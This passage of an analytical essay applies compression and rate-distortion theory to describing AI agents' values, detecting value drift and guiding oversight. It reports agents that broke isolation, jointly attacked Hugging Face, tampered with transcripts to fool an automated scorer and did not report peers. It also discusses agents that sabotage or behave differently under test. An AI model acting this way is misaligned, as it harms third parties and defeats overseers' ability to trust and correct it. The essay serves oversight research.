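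The overseer also has to know a lot about the agent before deciding which details to ignore. In practice, Grimm and colleagues' method learns from samples of what has happened, so an overseer who used it would miss the first act of sabotage, just as the two-part code does. The overseer can at least decide where to look by considering which acts would do the most harm. Even before any agent has destroyed a company's records, the overseer knows that doing so would be a disaster.

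### How much loss to tolerate

Often no short description leads to the right decision every time, so the overseer has to accept some loss. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression, describes the trade-off. Its central formula is

R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

X is the thing we are describing and Z is the description. I(X; Z) is how many bits of information Z keeps about X. The distortion d measures how much we lose by using Z in place of X. R(D) is the smallest number of bits that keeps the average loss at or below D.

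The formula leaves us to choose d. If it counts wrong predictions, we are back to frequency. To weight errors by their stakes, we can define it as the extra harm that comes from acting on the description:

d(x, z) = C(a_z, x) − C(a_x, x)

C(a, x) measures how bad it is to take action a when the agent is really x. The action a_z looks best to someone who has only the description, while a_x is actually best.

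Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each version of the agent either always or never asks before deleting files, and either always or never asks before using the network, with all four combinations equally likely. A full description takes two bits. Acting on a wrong belief about deletion costs $100, and acting on a wrong belief about the network costs $1. A one-bit description that gives only one habit leaves the overseer guessing about the other, and they will be wrong half the time. Whichever habit it gives, the expected number of errors is the same, but the overseer loses an average of 50 cents if it gives the deletion habit and $50 if it gives the network habit.

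Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply rate-distortion theory to reinforcement learning. Their distortion measures how far a simplified model departs from value equivalence. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the requirement becomes exact value equivalence as the allowed distortion falls to zero. Arumugam and Van Roy also prove a limit on how much reward their learning method gives up, either for the simplest model that keeps the loss within a chosen bound or for the best model that fits a given capacity.

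Their example is a task with many separate parts, in which the first part gives a reward of at most 1 at each step, the second at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3, and so on. If there are 1,000 parts, the first 100 account for about 69% of the maximum total reward. A learner with limited capacity should clearly ignore most of the rest. But the rewards fall gradually, so the task doesn't determine whether to stop at 50 parts or 150. Weighting by stakes determines which distinctions to keep first, but we still have to choose where to stop by deciding how much loss is acceptable.

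The average may not be the right thing to limit, either. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same average loss as a certain loss of $1,000. Someone who oversees a dangerous system may want to limit the worst loss as well.

### Small differences under strong optimization

Almost any difference between a powerful enough agent's values and ours might be harmful. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind with nearly all of our values except our dislike of repetition, which might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend but not care whether it had really done so. Yudkowsky accepts that not every such omission would ruin the future, but thinks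 that more than one would do so by itself.

If he is right, "it shares our values" could be true of an AI in almost every respect and still be disastrously misleading. *Complexity of value*, a page that Yudkowsky edited, makes the related claim that an AI would need goals that take a large amount of data to specify if it had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people.

The worry is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap between what an agent favours and what its user wants, and that these plans score highest by the agent's own standard. An agent that compares ten plans before acting will find such a plan about 0.1% of the time. An agent that compares a million will find about a hundred and almost certainly choose one of them. Although the two agents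 have the same values, exploiting the gap is rare for the weaker agent and normal for the stronger one. A description that compressed the weaker agent's record well but left out the exception would almost always mispredict the stronger agent.

Whether a small difference in values ruins the outcome depends on how the things we value combine. Suppose someone has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y.

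- If the outcome is worth √(x × y), the best division is 50 each, which is worth 50. An agent that cares only about x will produce an outcome worth nothing.
- If the outcome is worth √x + √y, an equal division is still best, at about 14.1. The agent that cares only about x will produce 10, or 71% of that.

In the first case, an agent that cares about both goods but gets their relative importance badly wrong does much better than one that leaves y out. If it maximizes x^0.9 × y^0.1, it will choose x = 90 and y = 10, for an outcome worth 30.

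In his example of boredom, Yudkowsky assumes that our values work like the first case. This is plausible for novelty, since even a wonderful experience seems to lose its worth if nothing else ever happens. It is less obvious for many other things we care about. He says a full defence would draw on much of his other writing, and the essay itself mostly gives examples.

*On the fragility of values* comes to a milder conclusion. It argues that an AI maximizing the sum of human values and some other goal would produce a good world, provided that the other goal could do only negligible harm by the standard of human values. Values would then be fragile while people are still defining them, but fairly robust once fully specified. A commenter on the post adds that a system can produce a lot of something without aiming at it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide, so an AI that didn't value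 novelty for its own sake might still produce some.

The useful part of this argument for describing an AI's values is the distinction between omitting something and giving it the wrong weight. A description with slightly inaccurate rates will often do little damage, but one that omits a whole consideration might do a great deal. Compression leaves out whatever has seldom affected the agent's behaviour, which could include a consideration the agent has rarely had the power to act on.

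But the argument doesn't support any particular finer level of description. If a single omission could be fatal and we can't tell which one, only a complete description is safe, and no overseer could read one. The argument is a stronger reason to limit how hard an agent optimizes and to keep the ability to correct it. The dispositions that would help, such as staying within its authorization and accepting correction, can be described at a fairly coarse level.

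### What compression gets right

The two-part code's delay in recognizing sabotage looks more reasonable given how little the overseer could have learned from the first act. About a trillion possible conditions take 40 bits to state. If each held in a random one in 10,000 decisions, about 40 million would hold for the first act and no other decision in the record. After the second act, about 1,500 would still fit by chance. The code switches to the longer description after the third act, when the expected number falls to about 0.05 and a condition that fits all three acts is probably the real one.

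Weighting the first act three times as heavily would make the code include a condition immediately, but it would be one of those 40 million, nearly all of which would fail to predict the second act. The weight changes which description is selected without adding any evidence. It is better to consider harm when deciding what to do than when estimating what is probably true. An overseer can suspend the agent after one act of sabotage without claiming to know what triggered it. Harm can still help us choose which details a limited description should keep, as in Grimm and colleagues' work, but we can't use it to find out what those details are.

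For the same reason, a simple description will often predict behaviour in new situations better than a complicated one that fits past behaviour more closely. Simple traits can also help predict rare behaviour. Training a model to write insecure code made its behaviour worse in other areas, so frequent minor misbehaviour may be evidence of serious misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Stress tests can also produce the rare cases. If testers could make the hidden condition hold in one decision out of every 100, the agent would sabotage six times in 600 decisions. Listing those acts would take 46 bits, so the 40-bit condition would be the shorter description without any weighting. In ordinary use, it would take about 30,000 decisions for the condition to become the shorter description.

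The testers would need some idea of the condition, since they could never find it by trying a trillion possibilities at random. They would probably start with situations where sabotage would do the most damage or most benefit the agent, so the choice of tests would again depend on the overseer's purposes. The method also fails if the agent can tell a test from real use and refrains from sabotage during the test. Even so, the shortage of rare events in ordinary records is a much weaker objection to compression when testers deliberately look for them.

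Coarse concepts may also be what overseers need most. An overseer who can rely on an agent's reports needs to know less about its separate habits with files, networks and money, because they can ask what it did. Overseers also have few options to choose from. Someone deciding whether to release, restrict, retrain or withdraw a model can use at most two bits of information about it, though working out those two bits may take a great deal of detail.

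However, an agent that lies once in 10,000 statements is honest by any standard based on frequency, and the one lie might be about sabotage. Safety sometimes depends less on how detailed a description is than on how many exceptions it allows. "It never conceals what it has deleted" is just as coarse as "it usually reports what it has deleted", but a single counterexample refutes the first. Compression allows exceptions whenever they take few bits to list, but an overseer may have to insist on a simple rule with almost no exceptions and test hard for violations.

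### Why did the agents join the attack?

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how several descriptions can fit the same conduct. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, working with a researcher from Redwood Research.

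The agents that attacked were a small share of those that OpenAI launched. "It works on its assigned task" would have described most of the others well, and a record of every agent's behaviour would compress well using that description, even though the exceptions were what mattered to Hugging Face.

Many of the agents that started communicating had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and believed that the automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive they found. The AI systems tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as wanting shared resources and credentials, 44 as exploring opportunistically, and 21 as wanting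 to help other agents. When asked for a single main motive, the AI systems chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

METR warns that it did not have time to check these tags carefully and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent's stated reasoning also may not be what caused its behaviour.

A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler description. Perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This covers most of the tagged motives at once, but it explains less well why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Some of those agents, though, believed they had already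 spoiled their own attempts. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed under pressure from the others, reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably close to zero anyway.

Other descriptions concern the limits the agents ignored. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. "It ignores the limits of its task when it can't succeed within them" fits that agent well, and so does "it follows the group". Neither description fits every agent. One recognized that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a proposal to ask a real researcher by email for access to data, because it judged that this would manipulate a person.

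We can't use compression to choose between these descriptions if we only have a record of who joined. All 100 agents in the sample joined, so recording each one's main motive would add about 1.3 bits per agent and save none elsewhere. The motives still matter to an overseer because they call for different responses. If the agents wanted to pass impossible tests, OpenAI should remove such tests and reward agents for reporting them. If they wanted to help one another, it should concentrate on keeping them apart. If they ignore limits whenever a task is hard enough, neither measure would be enough, and they could also ignore limits in ordinary work.

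The right level of detail also depends on the decision. Many agents were interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. The agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were thinking about how to avoid detection by humans. Knowing that the agents tampered with the transcripts is enough to decide whether to trust those transcripts, but someone deciding whether the agents were working against their human overseers also needs to know whom they meant to deceive, which the word "deceptive" doesn't specify.

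In one case, the shortest description of the agents' behavior is also the one needed for safety. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting humans to what was going on, and none that tried. The rule "It does not report other agents' misconduct" is short and has no known exceptions in these transcripts, which should worry anyone who plans to have AI agents supervise one another.

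Experiments could distinguish between some of the rival descriptions. If agents with solvable tasks joined similar attacks just as readily, the impossible tasks would not be the main explanation. If agents that couldn't communicate still tried to attack outside systems, loyalty to the group would not be the main explanation either. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

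## How would a compression-based level decide whether values have changed?

Suppose the developer and the critic have one record of the coding agent from before an update and one from after it. Compression gives them a test for value drift. If one description of the agent's values covers both periods in fewer bits than a separate description for each, its values have stayed the same. Otherwise they have changed. In symbols, we compare

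L(M) + L(D₁, D₂ | M)  with  L(M₁) + L(D₁ | M₁) + L(M₂) + L(D₂ | M₂)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the two records. Two descriptions never fit worse than one, but they take more bits to state.

*Detecting Hierarchical Changes in Latent Variable Models* (Fukushima and Yamanishi, 2020) uses this comparison to find changes in a stream of data. Its method slides a window along the stream and calculates how many bits per observation switching descriptions in the middle of the window would save. If the saving exceeds a threshold, the method reports a change. The paper proves an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm, and this limit falls exponentially as the threshold rises.

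### An update that swaps two rates

Before the update, the agent asks in 98% of decisions about files and 90% of decisions about the network. Suppose that afterwards these rates are swapped and the two kinds of decision stay equally common. The overall rate is 94% in both periods, so anyone who uses only that rate will find no change, however long the record.

If files and the network have separate rates, a single description of both periods has to set each rate at 94%, which takes 0.327 bits per decision. Using one description for each period takes 0.305 bits, about 0.022 fewer. But two descriptions contain four rates instead of two, and the extra two take ½ log₂ n bits each, or log₂ n in total, where n is the number of decisions across both periods. The change therefore shows up once 0.022 × n exceeds log₂ n, at roughly 390 decisions.

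This threshold depends on the code, as before. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) bases the penalty for each estimate on the number of observations behind it. Using that penalty would lower the threshold to about 210. If nobody announced the update, the description would also have to include the time of the change, which takes another log₂ n bits and raises the threshold to about 880.

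When nothing has changed, a test with two extra rates gives a false alarm only about once in n tries, but misses are more common. At 390 decisions, the extra rates save, on average, only as many bits as it takes to state them, and the test would catch a real swap little more than half the time.

The table compares all the ways of describing the two periods together.

| Description | Bits, 300 decisions | Bits, 500 decisions | Bits, 1,000 decisions |
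|---|---|---|---|
| One rate throughout | 102.3 | 168.2 | 332.4 |
| One rate for each period | 106.5 | 172.7 | 337.4 |
| Separate rates for files and network, unchanged | 106.5 | 172.7 | 337.4 |
| Separate rates for files and network in each period | 108.0 | 170.5 | 325.1 |

At 500 decisions, whether we find a change depends on which descriptions we compare. If we have already decided to separate files from the network, we find one, because the description with a change has a length of 170.5 and the one without has a length of 172.7. But the shortest description of all uses a single rate, with no change, and has a length of 168.2. The most detailed description doesn't become shorter than that until about 630 decisions. Over the two periods together, the agent asks equally often about files and the network, so separating them seems pointless unless we separate the periods too.

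### When to choose the grain

The verdict therefore depends on when the parties choose the grain. They can fix it before the update, choose it again afterwards, or report a verdict at every grain.

Fixing the grain beforehand, as *Value Drifts* does with its topics and stances, prevents anyone from choosing one to suit the result. For the coding agent, a record of more than 166 decisions from before the update would justify separate rates, and a long enough second record would then reveal the swap. But this rule misses new distinctions. If the updated agent asked less often at weekends, a description in terms of files and the network would show only a slight fall in both rates. A developer could also game the rule by recording just 100 decisions before the update. A single rate would then give the shorter two-part code, and no amount of later testing would reveal the swap.

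Choosing the level of description afterwards can uncover changes that nobody expected. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods for finding differences between models. Both methods take two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts and propose differences in ordinary language, which are then checked on 500 new prompts. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one method reported that the preview version used tables to organize information. The other reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

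Kempf and colleagues compared the two grains by having three language models rate how abstract each description was. They consider a description too narrow if it covers only a few examples and too broad if its only claim is that one model gives better answers. This standard is reasonable but relies on judgement. The methods can also miss what matters. Neither detected that one model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers.

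A critic can exploit this rule by searching until some distinction shows a change, and a developer can exploit it by choosing the grain from the pooled record, which favours the single rate. The best protection against a chance finding is to test it on fresh data. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the model's overall score on seven aspects of alignment fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But its score on self-interest, which measures whether it declines resources and powers it doesn't need, fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions about self-interest and found a fall of 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a measure is chosen for its large effect, but most of this change was real.

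Reporting every grain would have revealed both the flat overall score and the fall in self-interest. But a policy of withdrawing a model if its values drift needs a single answer. If a change at any grain counts, almost every update will count. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect tiny changes in a model by finding prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so that even a slight change can affect which one the model produces. The cause might be new training, but it might also be a lower-precision numerical format or different chips, so a change at this very fine grain reveals nothing about values. If a change must instead appear at every grain, the swap doesn't count, because the overall score stayed flat. A developer could also hide the one grain that changed among dozens that didn't.

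Fixing the grain is the best of the three rules for deciding whether values have changed, provided the first record is long enough. Searching afterwards is better for finding out what to include next time.

### When the best distinctions change

An update can also change which distinctions are worth making. Suppose the new agent asks before 98% of irreversible actions and 90% of reversible ones, whether they involve files or the network, and that half of file actions and half of network actions are reversible. If we keep the old distinction between files and the network, the new agent asks before 94% of actions of each type. If we instead distinguish reversible from irreversible actions, the old agent asked before 94% of each. The critic might say that the agent has stopped taking special care over files, while the developer might say that it has learned to take special care over irreversible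 actions.

The one-or-two test can still detect this change because both descriptions predict whether the agent asks. We can add up their bits without translating one description into the other. Fukushima and Yamanishi count a change in the structure of the best model as more drastic than a change in its parameters, and their method can distinguish the two. In a network of people, for example, it distinguishes a change in the number of groups from a change in how often members of a group contact each other. But we can't tell from a saving in bits whether the change is for the better.

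A finer description can cover both vocabularies:

| Action | Asks before the update | Asks after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, files | 98% | 98% |
| Reversible, files | 98% | 90% |
| Irreversible, network | 90% | 98% |
| Reversible, network | 90% | 90% |

The table shows that the agent now takes less care over reversible changes to files and more over irreversible network requests, which neither party could see alone. But we can only make this table if the old log recorded which actions could be undone. The number of rates also doubles with each added yes-or-no distinction, so ten distinctions would require 1,024 rates.

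Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to two observers who make the same predictions about the same things, but here the agent itself has changed. The theorem could help the developer and the critic understand each other's accounts of one version. To compare two versions, they would need a guarantee that they could work out every old term from the new description. They could then say whether the agent still asks before deleting files, but they might not know whether it mattered if the agent asked less often, and the translation might be too long to use.

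An old term can also keep its meaning but no longer serve its purpose. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses how an agent's goal may no longer be well defined if it refers to things in the agent's model of the world and the agent replaces that model. Rules for overseeing an agent face a similar problem. Suppose the updated agent never deletes files but moves them to a folder that empties itself after a week. "It asks before deleting files" is now trivially true, but users still lose files. To repair the rule, we have to go back to its purpose and apply it to every action that causes a user to lose data.

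Translation can create an apparent change in values. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's measured ideology depends on the language of the questionnaire. This difference could come from the model's answers or from the official translations, so the study tries alternative translations and rewordings within each language. Anyone who translates a description of values should check it in the same way.

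### Changes that are not changes in values

An agent may behave differently because its circumstances have changed. Suppose the coding agent keeps its original habits, but its users give it more network tasks, which rise from half of its decisions to nine-tenths. Its overall rate of asking falls from 94% to 90.8%. With about 2,100 decisions, the coarse test would wrongly indicate a change in values. The finer description avoids this error because it predicts the agent's response to each kind of situation, and we can encode the mix of situations separately.

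Other circumstances that affect behaviour are harder to list. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies three factors that may lead coding agents to break a constraint they were given: conflict with the model's own values, pressure from an adversary, and accumulated conversation history. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that minor changes to an agent's standing instructions can consistently alter its behaviour. A fair comparison of two versions of an agent therefore has to give both the same situations, instructions and history.

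In Kaplan's main experiment, the Qwen model's results depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering, which users can turn off. When 75% of the medical advice in its training was harmful, its self-interest score with reasoning on was only 1.2 points below that of a model trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. Measurements of the model's internal state also showed a large shift.

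Both results are correct, but a description that leaves out the reasoning setting can't fit both. The finer description "It seeks extra resources when it answers without reasoning" fits the evidence better. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could honestly report no drift, even though some customers turn reasoning off to save money.

A change in abilities or beliefs can also affect behaviour in the same way as a change in values. Suppose the agent asks before 99% of the deletions it recognizes. If it recognizes 99% of deletions, it asks before about 98% of them. If an update makes it worse at reading commands, so that it recognizes only 91%, it asks before about 90%. To test whether this explains the drop, we could label each command that deletes files and see whether the agent then asks 99% of the time. Similarly, if the agent may have stopped asking because it believes that every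 folder has a backup, we could tell it that there are no backups and see whether it starts asking again.

As Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, such experiments can't prove what the agent wants. They can show which of its conditional habits have changed, which is enough if a value is a lasting disposition. But a developer could explain away almost any change by citing a mistaken belief. That explanation should count only if correcting the belief restores the old behaviour in new cases. Even then, users may need protection, because an agent that deletes files by mistake can do as much damage as one that doesn't care.

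### Tests for language models

Several tests from 2024 to 2026 could carry out parts of this procedure. Many of them use betting, which is closely related to compression. If nothing has changed, nobody can expect to make money by betting at fair odds that something has, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, even if the bettor checks after every observation. Turning $1 into $20 corresponds to describing the data in about 4.3 fewer bits (log₂ 20) than under the no-change hypothesis.

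*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such a test to compare an updated model with the original, scoring both models' answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity. With hundreds of prompts, the test often detected models whose safety training the researchers had removed, and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. Users can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes. However, someone has to choose the behaviour in advance, and the test isn't designed for changes confined to a few rare situations.

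*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how much the grain matters in practice. When quality fell in only one topic, a test that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, while a test that tracked each topic separately did. The separate test requires more evidence to raise an alarm. With ten topics, the bettor needs ten times as much money, which corresponds to 3.3 more bits, exactly the number needed to name one topic out of ten.

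The apparent change may also come from whatever scores the answers, which is often another language model. To check this, Li has the scoring model repeatedly grade a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. If those grades shift, the scoring model has changed. This method correctly identified a new version of the scoring model in all 60 runs of one experiment.

The calculation for the swapped rates also assumed that decisions were independent, but answers to repeated questions are correlated. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and found that the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled, detecting the coding agent's swap would take about 1,200 decisions rather than 390. Kaplan also reports the smallest change each test could reliably detect, which ranged from about 3 to 11 points for self-interest.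 Anyone who reports no drift should include this figure, since a developer can almost always get that result by collecting too little data.

### Letting the stakes choose the variables

All these tests require someone to decide what to measure, which suggests a mixed rule in which people choose the variables by what is at stake, then use compression to choose the description within each one. Before the update, the developer and the critic would list the outcomes that could do serious harm, such as a user losing files without agreeing to it. They would also agree on a code, a record length and the situations to test, including rare and dangerous ones. For each variable, they would then compare one description with two. They would allow new distinctions within a variable if these saved more bits than it took to name them.

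Applied to the swapped rates, this mixed rule is more useful than compression alone because it separates whether values have changed from whether the change matters. Suppose that failing to ask costs $100 on average for files and $1 for the network. The expected harm per decision rises from $1.05 before the update to $5.01 after it, although the agent still asks 94% of the time. If only files matter, the parties can test files alone and would need about 166 decisions on average, across the two versions, to detect the change. If the two kinds of failure cost the same, the agent's habits have still changed but the expected harm hasn't, so there may be no reason to withdraw the update.

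The most serious objection is that the stakes almost entirely determine how fine-grained the description is. Once the parties have agreed to measure whether users lose files without their consent, compression determines only details, such as whether documents and temporary files need separate rates. The verdict therefore depends on somebody's purposes, as it does with value equivalence.

This describes the rule fairly but is only partly a criticism, because neither party can choose the verdict once they have fixed the variables and the code.

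The objection is harder to answer when nobody foresees the harm. If OpenAI had drawn up a list of variables before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it would probably have left out sycophancy, as its launch tests did, and the update would have passed under the mixed rule. An open-ended search might have shown that the new version flattered people more, but someone would still have had to decide that flattery was dangerous enough to belong on the list.
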